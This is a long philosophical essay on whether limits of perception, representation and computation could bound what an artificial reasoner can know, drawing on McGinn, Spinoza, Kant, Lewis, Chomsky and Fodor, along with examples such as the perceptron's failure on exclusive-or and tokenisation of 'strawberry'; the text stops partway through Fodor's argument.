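# Whether the limits of perception and reasoning could bound what an artificial reasoner can know

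## What it means for a reasoner to be unable to know something

A dog cannot know that electrons carry a negative charge, and no amount of training or exposure to electrical devices would change that. Philosophers use cases like this to ask whether there are truths that people likewise cannot know but that a differently built mind might grasp easily. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn argued that there are, and he introduced the term cognitive closure. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of it.

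Could there also be truths that an artificial reasoner is unable to know, as a dog is unable to know about electrons? An artificial reasoner here means a machine that forms representations from input and draws conclusions from them. Today that is usually a neural network, often with tools such as a search engine.

A dog cannot know about electrons because it has no way to form the concept of one. Its senses are not the obstacle, since people cannot see electrons either. Physicists inferred the electron from things they could see, such as a glowing beam in a glass tube that bends near a charged plate, and a dog in the laboratory could have watched the beam bend. McGinn suggests that dogs and monkeys may have minds of the sort that David Hume wrongly attributed to people, in which every idea copies something the senses have presented. In *The Brain and its Boundaries* (1991), a scornful review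 of McGinn's book, Daniel Dennett pointed out that a monkey cannot understand questions about electrons any more than the answers, so it "isn't baffled, not even a little bit". A language model can write out almost any question in good English, so if there are concepts it cannot form, this will be harder to recognise than it is in a monkey.

### Networks, language models and Turing machines

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers. Its units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), applies a simple function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer.

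Training adjusts those numbers. Engineers feed in an example, compare the output with a target, and compute the loss, a single number that measures the error. Backpropagation, an algorithm built on the chain rule of calculus, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. The training program then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the cycle many times. The target can be a human label, a part of the data that the network has to predict from the rest, or a reward for success at a task. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2025) describes all of these as ways of minimising an error. Nobody writes down the rules that the network ends up following, but designers choose the number of layers and units. This choice fixes the set of functions that training can select from, which learning theorists call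 the hypothesis class.

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After "the electron carries a negative", a good model puts most of the probability on "charge". A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After training a model to predict text, developers usually train it further using human ratings or rewards, and many connect the finished model to documents, calculators or a memory.

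Some later results concern what no computer can do, so they need a definition of a computer that does not depend on hardware. Alan Turing supplied one in 1936. His machine, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machine*, has a head that scans a tape of squares, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every step it reads one square, writes a 0 or a 1 there, moves to a neighbouring square and enters a new state. A fixed table of instructions determines what it writes, where it moves and which state it enters, based on its current state and the symbol it reads. Turing arrived at the design by thinking about a person calculating on paper. According to Harvey Mudd College's *Turing Machines*, he assumed that such a person can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance and can be in only finitely many "states of mind". *Turing Machines* calls the second assumption the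 least convincing of Turing's, though not obviously wrong.

A universal Turing machine can run the program of any other Turing machine. The model is most useful for showing what computers cannot do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, if no Turing machine can compute a function, then no computer that anyone could ever build can compute it either. This limit applies to a neural network running on a chip. Real computers can do less than Turing machines because their memory is finite, while a Turing machine's tape is unlimited.

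### Four points at which knowledge can fail

A reasoner may be unable to know a fact for any of four reasons. Its input may never contain the information. It may be unable to represent the answer, or unable to derive it with the computation it has. Or it may reach the right answer but be unable to tell that it is right.

A reasoner may be unable to know something because its input leaves out the information it needs. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a language model that reads the words "say that again and see what happens" and misses the threat, which anyone in the room would have heard in the speaker's voice. If two conversations differ only in tone, one a threat and the other a joke between friends, their transcripts are identical, and a machine that has only the transcript cannot tell them apart.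 Better reasoning would not help, but hearing the conversation would. Quattrociocchi and colleagues count this as a difference between people and language models, which seems hasty, since a person who reads the same transcript lacks the same cues.

The single-layer perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt built, shows a failure of representation. Hila recounts the famous case: it cannot compute "exclusive or", the function that answers yes when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The proof takes a few lines. With inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂, the perceptron answers yes when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* is greater than zero, where training may set the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the bias *b* to any values. The four possible inputs then impose four demands:

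- for (0, 0), where the answer is no: *b* ≤ 0
- for (1, 0), where it is yes: *w*₁ + *b* > 0
- for (0, 1), where it is yes: *w*₂ + *b* > 0
- for (1, 1), where it is no: *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* ≤ 0

Adding the two "yes" conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0, hence *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* > −*b*. Since *b* is at most zero, −*b* is at least zero, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* is positive and the last condition fails. No amount of training on the four cases will give the perceptron weights that work, because none exist. Such weights do exist for a network with a second layer of units.

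A computer given only the product of two 300-digit prime numbers has enough information to find them, because the product determines its two prime factors. It also has ample room to store them and a method for finding them, which is to try each possible divisor in turn. But that can take about 10³⁰⁰ divisions, more than any physical machine could complete. This is a failure of derivation, and it depends on the method used, since a faster algorithm or a different kind of computer might be able to find the factors.

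If someone supplies the two factors of a number, one multiplication confirms that they are right. Few answers are so easy to check. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) describes software agents whose design erases the boundary between what they have observed and what a model has generated. For example, an agent might ask a second language model for the boiling point of a solvent and file the reply beside a thermometer reading, with both labelled "tool result". The reply may well be true, but nothing in the file distinguishes it from an invented figure, so the agent cannot tell that it is true. *Semantic Laundering* compares this to Edmund Gettier's cases in epistemology, in which someone has a true belief and what looks like a good reason for it, but the reason has no connection with what makes the belief true.

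Distinguishing these cases matters because they have different remedies. Adding a microphone or a faster chip would not help the perceptron. A wrong answer alone is not enough to identify its cause. When a language model gives a false date of birth for an obscure chemist, its training text may never have included the date, or the model may have had the date but failed to check its answer against it.

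### When a failure is a limit

Most such failures are unlike the dog's. In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017), who are critics of McGinn, make explicit three conditions that his notion of closure relies on. They hold that each condition is necessary for closure and that the three together are sufficient.

A failure to know something counts as an inability in the relevant sense only if it comes from the reasoner's own mind. Nobody on Earth can observe events beyond the edge of the observable universe because of where we are. A visitor with better senses and a better brain would do no better from here. Vlerick and Boudry add the example of truly indeterministic processes. If there are any, even a god-like mind could not predict their outcomes with certainty. So a machine that fails at these things doesn't show a weakness specific to machines.

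The failure must also hold in principle. A fact does not count if people will never learn it only because they lack time, money or interest. Vlerick and Boudry borrow Noam Chomsky's distinction between problems, which are unsolved but solvable, and mysteries, which the human mind could never solve. Finally, the failure must be complete, so that the knower cannot produce a true theory of the thing at all. The condition therefore concerns whether the knower can represent the thing accurately (representational access), not whether it can intuitively grasp a representation it already has (imaginative understanding).

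By these standards the transcript is no cognitive limit, because the trouble lies in what the model received. Nor is the factoring case, since more time would settle it. The perceptron comes closest to the dog. The source is its own construction, and neither data nor patience will help. (One could quibble about completeness, since it can get three of the four cases right, but no setting of its weights computes the function.)

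But adding one layer removed the perceptron's limit. McGinn defines limits relative to types of mind, and biology determines a dog's type. When an engineer adds a layer to a network, the three conditions don't determine whether the result is the old reasoner repaired or a new one. A limit in principle therefore has to mean a limit that no added time, data or effort removes while the reasoner stays the same kind, and anyone who claims such a limit for machines has to specify the kind. It could be a network with particular weights, any network with a particular layout, or a network together with its tools. The broadest kind is anything that computes, and no engineer could overcome a limit on that kind by building a different machine.

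### What "know" can mean for a machine

Philosophers generally agree that knowledge requires true belief, but they disagree about what else it requires. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) reviews five definitions and formalises each for language models. It begins with the most permissive, Crispin Sartwell's, which requires only true belief. Sartwell argues that lucky guesses do not count as knowledge because they are not beliefs, which must belong to a system of related beliefs.

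Reliabilism also requires that a belief be reliably connected to the truth. On the version that Alvin Goldman published in 1979, a belief is justified when it results from a process that mostly yields true beliefs, such as perception or memory but not wishful thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) also reports David Armstrong's comparison of a belief that reliably indicates the truth with a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. Since a thermometer can serve as its model, the theory seems applicable to machines. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) extends it to computation by evaluating the computational process that performs a task, though mainly to determine when people may rely on the output.

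Many philosophers think reliability is not enough for knowledge. Laurence BonJour's counterexample is Norman, a man with a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance and no evidence that he has it. His clairvoyance gives him the true belief that the President is in New York City. BonJour denies that this belief is justified, because Norman has no reason, from his own perspective, to hold it. On views of this sort, a knower needs access to the grounds for its belief.

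Two 2025 papers argue that language models fall short of the more demanding standard. Hila uses Ernest Sosa's distinction between animal knowledge, which requires only a reliable process, and reflective knowledge, which also requires a justification of one's own methods. In Hila's view, neural networks have something like animal knowledge. They lack reflective knowledge because they have no access to the reasons that make their information well founded, and because they depend on samples that humans control and cannot weigh evidence for themselves. They can still reliably pass on knowledge that people have already justified. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) similarly concludes that results exchanged only among machines amount to animal knowledge at most. Hila's argument fits a model that has learned only from human text better than one that also learns from a program that checks its results,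 since the program's output need not repeat anything a person has written. Hila also says that reflective access cannot be engineered "at present", which does not establish a limit in principle.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues go further and deny that language models are epistemic agents at all. They describe text generation as a random walk from token to token. On their account, a model distinguishes likely continuations from unlikely ones but never true from false, and it has no internal means of testing or withdrawing a claim. They hold that this would remain so even if every output were accurate. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) records that hallucinations, the confident falsehoods of language models, have become less common, but a lower error rate does not answer this argument.

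The argument is weakest where it moves from how a model delivers its answers to what it can contain. Knowing that a network outputs probabilities for the next token doesn't tell us what it computes to arrive at them, and Hila grants that language models contain robust representations of their data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers can now look for such representations inside the network instead of relying on behaviour alone. Whether a model believes anything is just as contested. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), several philosophical theories of belief imply that language agents, which are programs built around a language model, do have beliefs. But in the tests in *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), models were confident and accurate when they received true evidence, responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence, and lost accuracy when the evidence was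 irrelevant.

The thinner sense of knowledge is more useful for studying limits. As a working definition, an artificial reasoner knows something when it has a true representation of it, produced by a process that reliably produces true representations. Reflective knowledge requires at least this much, so a machine that cannot know a truth in the thin sense cannot know it reflectively either. But a limit on reflective knowledge need not be a limit on knowledge in the thin sense. Someone who denies that machines are epistemic agents rules out their knowing any truth, whether the electron's charge or the sum of two and two, and so learns nothing about which truths are harder for machines to reach than others.

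The working notion leaves open whether machines have beliefs and whether anyone should hold them answerable for what they assert. It also inherits what epistemologists call the generality problem. When a model correctly answers a question about a solvent, we can describe the process as this model answering a question, or as this model answering a chemistry question late in a long conversation. The two descriptions may have quite different success rates, and it is unclear which one counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Earl Conee and Richard Feldman think the prospects for a principled choice are bleak. Experimenters simply stipulate a choice when they select the test questions.

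This notion also has an awkward consequence for failures of verification. It implies that Norman knows where the President is, and that a model that answers reliably but cannot check its answers still knows them. Being unable to check prevents a reasoner from knowing something only when it makes the reasoner less reliable, as when a model produces one true answer among several false ones and cannot pick it out.

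## Knowing things only in the forms a mind allows

A dog in a laboratory can see an electron beam bend without having any idea of an electron. Baruch Spinoza thought that people are in a similar position towards nearly everything that exists. In the *Ethics* (1677), he argued that reality has infinitely many basic natures and that a human mind can know only two of them. A century later, Immanuel Kant argued that we know things only as they appear in space and time, which are our own ways of perceiving them. Both arguments start from what a mind is or how it gets information, and they depend little on anything specific to people, so they may apply to machines too.

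### Spinoza and the unknown attributes

Spinoza held that there is only one substance, which he called God or nature. Its attributes are its basic natures, and its modes are the particular forms it takes. A rock is a mode under the attribute of extension, and someone's idea of the rock is a mode under the attribute of thought. Spinoza defined God as a substance with infinitely many attributes, each expressing an eternal and infinite essence (*Ethics*, Part I, Definition 6), but he stated that we feel and perceive no particular things except bodies and ways of thinking (Part II, Axiom 5).

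An axiom comes without a proof, and in July 1675 Spinoza's friends asked him for one. Georg Schuller wrote on behalf of the mathematician Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus, who wanted a direct demonstration that thought and extension are the only attributes we can know. Spinoza's *Correspondence* (2014) contains the exchange. His reply, Letter 64, goes roughly like this:

1. What a thing can do depends entirely on its essence.
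2. The essence of a human mind is to be the idea of an existing body.
3. So the mind can understand only what that idea contains, or what follows from it.
4. The body depends on God only as an extended thing, and the idea of the body depends on God only as a thinking thing. The idea therefore gives knowledge of God under those two attributes alone.
5. Nobody can infer one attribute from another.
6. So a human mind cannot know any other attribute.

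Tschirnhaus wrote back in August with a good objection. Spinoza had said that a mind and its body are one thing, expressed once in thought and once in extension. If there are infinitely many attributes, that thing must have infinitely many other expressions, so Tschirnhaus asked why his mind perceives only the one in extension. In the surviving fragment of his answer, Spinoza replied that God's intellect contains an idea of every expression, but that these ideas have no connection with one another, so they make up infinitely many minds instead of one.

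The only explanation this answer gives for why I lack the other ideas is that they belong to other minds. It is still unclear why an idea of my body should have no connection with ideas of the same thing under another description. The answer also makes thought much richer than any other attribute, because thought needs a separate idea for every expression in every other attribute.

Jonathan Bennett proposed a way to avoid the problem. Spinoza often used "infinite" to mean something close to "all", so a God with infinite attributes might have every attribute there is, and there might be only two, both of which we know. *A Substance Consisting of an Infinity of Attributes* calls the proposal surprising and lists Bennett's reasons, including that the *Ethics* never discusses the supposed other attributes in any detail.

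Spinoza's proof that we can know only two attributes, thought and extension, assumes nothing about human anatomy except that we have bodies. He thought that every body has a corresponding idea, so a robot's mind would also be the idea of a body, and the same limit would apply to it. Better sensors might teach it more about the physical world, but no redesign would let it know a third attribute. The proof depends on the claim that a mind is the idea of a body, and a reader who doubts that claim has little reason to accept the rest.

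### Kant on space and time

Kant's argument in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised in 1787) begins with how we become aware of objects and needs no theory of substance. An intuition, in his vocabulary, is a direct awareness of a particular object. We have intuitions only when something affects us, and we sense anything outside ourselves as being somewhere. Kant thought we could not have learned the idea of space from experience, because any experience of outer things already presents them in space. He also thought we can know in advance that geometry applies to every object we will meet only if space belongs to our way of perceiving. He called space and time the forms of our intuition.

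Kant says in the Critique of Pure Reason that we cannot judge whether the intuitions of other thinking beings are subject to the conditions that limit ours (A27/B43, the page numbers in the first and second editions). He later allows that perhaps all finite thinking beings must intuit things in space and time, as we do, though nobody can decide the matter (B72). Even so, their intuition would depend on objects that already exist and affect them. Kant contrasts this with intellectual intuition, which would bring its own object into existence and which he thinks could belong only to God.

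So the forms may be peculiar to us, but every finite thinker depends on being affected by objects. In the translation that Robichaud (2011) uses in *What Lies Beneath?*, Kant calls complaints that we have no insight into the inner nature of things "completely unreasonable and stupid", because they amount to a wish to know things without senses.

An old objection, usually credited to Adolf Trendelenburg, is that Kant overlooked the possibility that space is both the form of our intuition and a feature of things as they are. The objection seems right, but it does less damage to Kant's claim that we cannot know things as they are than to his claim that they are not spatial. If things would look spatial to us either way, we cannot tell from how they look whether they are.

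Readers of Kant also disagree about what a "thing in itself" is. On one reading, appearances and things in themselves are two sets of objects, and the objects we know are in some sense mental. A machine with different forms of intuition would then seem to inhabit a separate world of appearances. On another reading, there is one set of objects, which we can consider either as they appear to us or apart from how they appear. The machine would then encounter the same objects we do, though they would appear differently to it, and we could compare our findings with its own.

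### What effects leave open

Rae Langton's book *Kantian Humility* (1998) develops a version of the one-object reading. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, its central distinction is between things in themselves, which are substances with intrinsic properties, and phenomena, which are their relational properties. An intrinsic property is one that a thing has in itself and could have even if nothing else existed. In *Reply to Lorne Falkenstein* (2011), Langton calls our ignorance of intrinsic properties epistemic humility and denies that it is idealism. On this view, tables and electrons are real, and we know a lot about them.

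Her argument works independently of Kant's claims about space and time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Humility Regarding Intrinsic Properties* sets out its parts, which we can number:

1. We can know a thing only in so far as it affects us, directly or through instruments.
2. Things affect us through their causal powers, such as an electron's power to repel other electrons.
3. A thing's intrinsic properties do not fix its causal powers.
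4. So its intrinsic properties remain unknown to us.

James Van Cleve objected that the third premise is not enough to support the conclusion. It implies that two things could be alike in themselves and yet behave differently. To show that we can't infer a thing's intrinsic properties from its behaviour, the argument needs the converse, that two things could behave alike and yet differ in themselves. Frank Jackson likewise thought that the argument was incomplete without a premise of this kind.

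David Lewis defended that premise in "Ramseyan Humility" (2009). The title refers to Frank Ramsey, who showed how to rewrite a scientific theory without naming the properties it introduces. Suppose physicists had a complete, true theory. We could replace the words "charge" and "mass" by writing that there are properties X and Y such that things with X attract and repel one another in certain ways, things with Y resist acceleration, and so on. The rewritten theory would make the same predictions, but all we would learn from it about charge is that it is whatever property plays the charge role.

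In an imagined world, the two properties swap roles, so the one that resists acceleration here does the attracting and repelling there, and vice versa. The rewritten theory is true in both worlds and every instrument gives the same readings, so we could not find out by observation which world we live in. Lewis added a variant in which a property from outside our world, or one that exists here but does nothing, takes over a role. Either way, we can know that something occupies the role without knowing what it is. The argument assumes that the laws of nature could have been different, which some philosophers deny.

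Robichaud notes that every humility thesis combines a claim that some part of the world exists with a claim that we are ignorant of it. Dispositionalists reject the first claim. They hold that the most basic properties simply are powers, so that once you know everything that charge does, you know what charge is. James Ladyman and Don Ross go further and argue that quantum physics rules out individual objects with intrinsic natures.

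### Schaffer's reply to Lewis

Jonathan Schaffer's *Quiddistic Knowledge* (2005) replies to a version of Lewis's paper that circulated before its publication. Schaffer accepts that the swapped worlds are possible and that properties have intrinsic natures, which he calls quiddities, but he denies that this prevents us from knowing those natures. Lewis's reasoning becomes the familiar argument that you cannot know you have hands, because you might be dreaming, if "which property plays which role" is replaced with "which reality lies behind which appearance". Schaffer concludes that doubt about quiddities is only ordinary scepticism about the external world "writ small", and that the same answer will work for both.

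He then goes through the standard answers. A reliabilist can say we know that an electron has charge if measurement is a reliable process, whatever happens in remote possible worlds. Someone who relies on inference to the best explanation can say that stories about swapped properties explain our evidence less well. The working definition of knowledge in the previous section is reliabilist, so a machine with a good voltmeter could know about charge under that definition.

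The two cases may not be as similar as Schaffer thinks. Inference to the best explanation works by comparing rival hypotheses, and Dustin Locke points out that Lewis's swapped worlds give us no basis for choosing between them, since neither is simpler than the other. Alastair Wilson also argues that scepticism about quiddities is much harder to avoid than scepticism about the external world. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Quiddistic Knowledge, Quiddistic Belief*, says the difference is that we have beliefs about tables, which the sceptic calls unjustified, but don't even have beliefs about intrinsic natures.

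Schwarz's point seems the most damaging, because a reliable belief-forming process is no help if we cannot form the belief. But it depends on what it takes to have a belief about something. Ann Whittle observes that we identify Napoleon by what he did and by his connections to us, without having to distinguish him from a possible double who did the same things. If that is enough for Napoleon, it seems it should be enough for charge. Lewis regarded this kind of move as "cheating". On his view, we can truly say that the bearer of the charge role is whatever bears it, but we have no idea which proposition we have expressed.

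Philosophers disagree about how much we would be missing. Whittle argues that Lewis's basic properties have no features apart from their roles, so we would be ignorant only of their bare identities. Lewis was untroubled by this ignorance and asked, "Whoever promised me that I was capable in principle of knowing everything?" Robichaud thinks it matters more, because for all we know the hidden properties might be mental. Nobody thinks it would make any prediction wrong, however, since the swapped worlds agree on everything observable.

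### Machines that learn by being affected

If Langton's argument works for people, it also works for machines, because none of its premises is specific to people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the thesis as covering human beings and "any knowers that share our general ways of knowing", and in Langton's argument the relevant way of knowing is being affected by things. A camera responds to light and a particle detector responds to particles. A language model trained on text is affected indirectly, through people who saw things and wrote about them. An engineer could type the electron's charge into a program, but physicists had to measure it first.

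Lewis's limit isn't specific to machines, since any mind that learns about things from their effects would face it. It therefore barely meets Vlerick and Boudry's requirement that a cognitive limit come from the reasoner's own mind. A being with Kant's intellectual intuition would escape it. The nearest thing to such a being in engineering is perhaps a program that writes its own simulated world and so knows the rules without observing anything. But that knowledge doesn't extend to the intrinsic nature of the chips that run the simulation.

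Kant's idea of forms of intuition can be applied to particular machines, because every artificial reasoner can learn only from input in a certain format. An image classifier receives a grid of numbers, a few for each pixel, and a language model receives a sequence of tokens from a fixed list. These formats resemble Kant's forms in that they precede and shape all of the machine's experience, but engineers choose them and can replace them. Engineers can also examine a format from outside and see what it leaves out, which nobody can do with human intuition.

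A format does not by itself restrict what a machine can represent. Text is a line of symbols, yet it can describe a cube by listing the coordinates of its eight corners. Mathematicians likewise use coordinates to work out the geometry of four-dimensional shapes they cannot picture. A format does limit a machine when it removes a distinction, as a transcript removes the tone of voice that separates a threat from a joke.

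### A machine built on Kant's conditions

Kant thought that having sensations in space and time was still not enough for experience. A mind must also combine them into a single coherent picture of a world, an activity that he called apperception. Richard Evans, then at DeepMind, turned this idea into a program. Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019), in *Making sense of sensory input*, describe the Apperception Engine, which takes a short sequence of sensor readings and searches for a theory that would produce them. The theory consists of objects, initial conditions, rules for how things change, and constraints on what can be true together. It also has to meet four conditions of unity:

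- a chain of relations connects every object to every other (spatial unity)
- every concept belongs to some constraint, as when each sensor is either on or off (conceptual unity)
- everything true at one moment satisfies all the constraints (static unity)
- causal rules link each moment to the next (temporal unity)

*Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (2020), by the same team, works through a small example. Two sensors, *a* and *b*, are each on or off over ten time steps, and some readings are missing. In one theory, each sensor cycles through three hidden states, on in two and off in the third, and the two sensors are out of step. In another, the sensors form a ring with a third cell that no sensor detects, and each passes its value to its neighbour. In a third, the sensors themselves move around a ring of two black cells and one white one. All three theories fit the readings and predict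 that both sensors will be on at step ten.

The engine selects the theory with the lowest cost, which is roughly the shortest. The costs here are 16, 12 and 17, so it selects the theory with the unseen third cell. Dustin Locke said we cannot make this kind of comparison between Lewis's worlds. Swapping the roles of two basic properties would leave the cost unchanged, so the engine would have no basis for choosing.

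The tests covered five kinds of task. The program counted as right only if it predicted every hidden reading. For a row of eleven on-off cells, random guessing would do this about once in 2,000 tries.

| Task | Number of tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Cellular automata (rows of cells that change by a simple rule) | 256 | 97.3% |
| Drum rhythms and nursery tunes | 30 | 73.3% |
| "Seek Whence" sequence puzzles | 30 | 76.7% |
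| Combining different senses into one object | 20 | 85.0% |
| Objects that pass out of sight | 20 | 90.0% |

Evans and colleagues report that the engine significantly outperformed their neural network baselines, which typically did poorly at combining the senses and failed on hidden objects. The engine reached human-level performance on the sequence puzzles. Switching off any one of the unity conditions made its performance noticeably worse.

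These results support a modest version of Kant's claim. The conditions help a program learn from very little data (under 300 bits per sequence), presumably because they rule out many useless theories. The results don't establish Kant's stronger claim that experience is impossible without unity, because they show only that the program does worse when it loses a condition. The engine also had help, since the experimenters had already converted its input into tidy logical statements, the tasks contained no noise, and each domain came with its own templates for possible theories. The neural baselines date from 2019 and 2020, so they are poor evidence about today's networks.

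### Tokens and letters

The form of a language model's input can make a simple question hard to answer. Before a model sees any text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into pieces from a fixed list and replaces each piece with its number on the list. Suppose the tokeniser cuts "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", and their numbers are 812, 97 and 4410. If the model is asked how many times the letter *r* occurs, it has to answer from those three numbers, which contain no letters, whereas someone reading the word on a page can count. Models got this question wrong so often that the mistake became well known.

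A model can still learn how its tokens are spelled. Each number on the list stands for exactly one string of letters, and although the model never sees the list, its training text contains many clues to it. People spell words out, compile dictionaries, explain acronyms, and make typing errors that the tokeniser splits differently. From enough such text, a network can learn that token 812 contains one *r*, token 97 none and token 4410 two, which gives 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. It can get the answer wrong if it has never learned the spelling of a rare token, or if it has learned the spellings but miscounts.

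An illiterate speaker of English is in much the same position. She hears "strawberry" as a series of sounds and cannot say how many *r*s it has, but she can learn to spell. The model also has quicker remedies. A user can type the word with spaces between the letters, which normally gives each letter its own token, or the model can write a one-line program to count the *r*s. Developers can also train a model on single characters from the start, though that changes the reasoner instead of just teaching it something new. Since the other remedies work on the same model, tokenisation does not put spelling beyond its reach in principle.

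To make spelling unknowable, we would need a tokeniser with one number for each whole word and a training text in which nothing depended on spelling. Two languages that differed only in spelling would then produce the same stream of numbers, and no network could tell which one it was reading. This is Lewis's swap on a small scale, except that a spelling book would settle the question here, while on his account we could not learn from any further observation which property plays which role.

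## The argument that every mind is closed to some truths

We cannot tell Lewis's swapped worlds apart because every instrument would give the same readings in both. But a mind could have all the readings it needs and still fail to know something because it cannot form the concepts to make sense of them. The dog that watches an electron beam bend is in this position. McGinn argued that people are in the same position when they try to understand how the brain produces consciousness. Noam Chomsky and Jerry Fodor had already argued, on more general grounds, that we should expect such gaps in any mind with a definite structure.

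### Closure and the Humean mind

By McGinn's definition, a type of mind is cognitively closed to a property *P* or a theory *T* if and only if its procedures for forming concepts cannot extend to grasping *P* or understanding *T*.

McGinn calls a problem absolutely closed if no possible mind could solve it. Problems in elementary arithmetic are only relatively closed, because people can solve them even though armadillos can't. Even if every mind is closed to some problem, it doesn't follow that they are all closed to the same one. A machine might be unable to solve some problems but still be able to solve all the ones that we can't.

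Few people dispute that perception has limits of this sort. People cannot see ultraviolet light, though bees can, and it burned people's skin long before anyone had a concept of it. McGinn argues that properties a mind cannot conceive are likewise no less real, because what exists does not depend on who can think about it. He uses Kant's word "noumenal" to describe such a property in relation to that mind.

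People cannot see ultraviolet light, but they learned about it by forming hypotheses. A Humean mind, in which every idea copies something the senses have presented, couldn't do this. Suppose such a mind watches a sealed canister of gas over a flame. It sees the readings on a thermometer and a pressure gauge rise together, and it might even work out the exact ratio. A physicist would explain the ratio by the motion of molecules, which move faster in a hotter gas and so hit the walls harder and more often. The Humean mind cannot perceive molecules, so it cannot think of them. McGinn says it could not know whether the link between temperature and pressure is necessary or contingent, and that if it had an inkling that something needed explaining, it would be permanently puzzled.

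A mind that lacked the concepts a physicist uses to explain gas pressure could still predict the reading on a pressure gauge about as well as the physicist can, at least for ordinary gases at ordinary pressures. So accurate predictions are weak evidence that a mind, or a machine, has the concepts that explain what it predicts.

The Humean mind is also more limited than any Hume described. Hume thought we can enlarge, shrink and recombine our ideas, so a mind on his model could imagine marbles too small to see. Tiny marbles hitting a wall are most of what the explanation needs. Later in the same paper, McGinn says people arrived at the concept of a molecule in roughly this way. How far a mind can get beyond its perceptions therefore depends a great deal on what it can do with its ideas.

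### Chomsky on scope and limits

Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people could solve, from mysteries, which they could not. In Landau and Chomsky's *Part 5* (2020), the end of a long interview, he traces this distinction to an essay he published in 1976. He adds that the structure of our minds should limit which questions we can formulate as well as which we can answer.

Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, points out that the genes that enable an embryo to grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings. An organism whose genes imposed no constraints would become a shapeless blob, moulded by accidents of its surroundings. He sees no reason for minds to be different. Rats never learn a maze in which the correct turns depend on prime numbers, however much training they get, because they lack the concept of a prime. People need instruments to navigate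 as ants and bees do. Chomsky thinks "truism" would be a better name for the belief that some things are beyond human understanding, which the philosopher Owen Flanagan called "the new mysterianism".

Chomsky models this argument on his theory of language. He argues that the evidence from which children learn their language's grammar is too thin to determine it, so they must start with built-in assumptions about what a grammar can be. Those assumptions make human languages easy to learn but put other possible languages out of reach. He suggests that people also have a "science-forming faculty", which lets them think of certain theories and never others. *Chomsky's Problem/Mystery Distinction* (2021), which evaluates the analogy critically, reports that he regards convergence as a key sign of this faculty. Similarly, a machine learning program cannot generalise to new cases without an inductive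 bias, meaning a preference among hypotheses that fit its data equally well.

Chomsky's main historical example is gravity. Galileo and his successors thought a theory was intelligible only if a skilled craftsman could in principle build what it described from parts that push on one another. Newton's gravity failed this test because it acted across empty space. Newton himself called the idea "so great an Absurdity" that no competent thinker could believe it. Chomsky says that scientists never solved this mystery, and instead lowered their aim from understanding the world to finding theories they could understand.

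This is probably not a case of closure in McGinn's sense. Newton had a theory of gravity accurate enough to predict the motions of the planets, but he lacked an intuitive grasp of how gravity could work. Einstein's theory later removed the instantaneous action at a distance, though it did not restore an explanation in terms of parts pushing on one another.

The physicist David Deutsch has argued that progress is unbounded once people learn to look for good explanations. Chomsky answers that something infinite can still have limits. English has infinitely many sentences, but none of them is a Greek sentence, and there are infinitely many integers, but they don't include all the real numbers.

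He is right that an infinite stock of thoughts need not include every thought. But Greek is an awkward example, since nearly everything people say in Greek they can also say in English. Vlerick (2014) raises a more general version of this objection in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*. Alien scientists might have theories that no human could understand. It doesn't follow that any part of the world is beyond human understanding, because we might be able to describe the same part in our own way.

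The real numbers are a better example. We can represent one half with a pair of integers, 1 and 2, but Georg Cantor proved that no scheme can give every real number its own finite list of integers. Any mind or computer that uses finite symbols has this limit. But it is hard to say what anyone loses by it, because someone confined to one such scheme could not single out a number that the scheme misses.

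In 1989, McGinn took seriously Chomsky's suggestion that whatever makes us good at some tasks makes us bad at others. He rejects this idea in a later essay, *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, where he asks why being good at knowing some things should make a mind bad at knowing others. If it had to, an all-knowing being would be a contradiction, and he doesn't think it is one. He thinks the better explanation for our limits is that brains use energy, and animals evolved the abilities they needed, which did not include solving philosophical problems.

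If that is the explanation, human limits are a poor guide to the limits of machines. An engineer can supply more electricity than any animal could get from food, and can train a machine on tasks that were useless to our ancestors. Developers will not pay for every ability, but a budget sets a limit in principle only if we define the kind of reasoner by its budget.

### Fodor's argument applied to a network

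Chomsky's argument is about organisms, but Fodor's needs only the premise that a mind has some structure. Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, used the term epistemic boundedness for the thesis that constraints within the mind limit the kinds of problems that people can solve. His reason, which Vlerick quotes, is that any psychology must credit the mind with built-in structure, because unstructured things such as bricks don't have beliefs and don't learn. He found it hard to see how a mind could have such structure without its ruling out some beliefs. Vlerick reconstructs the argument roughly like this:

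1. Human minds have built-in structure.
2. Built-in structure constrains which beliefs a mind can entertain.
3. A mind with such constraints cannot entertain some true and non-trivial beliefs.
4. So there are true and non-trivial beliefs that human minds cannot entertain.

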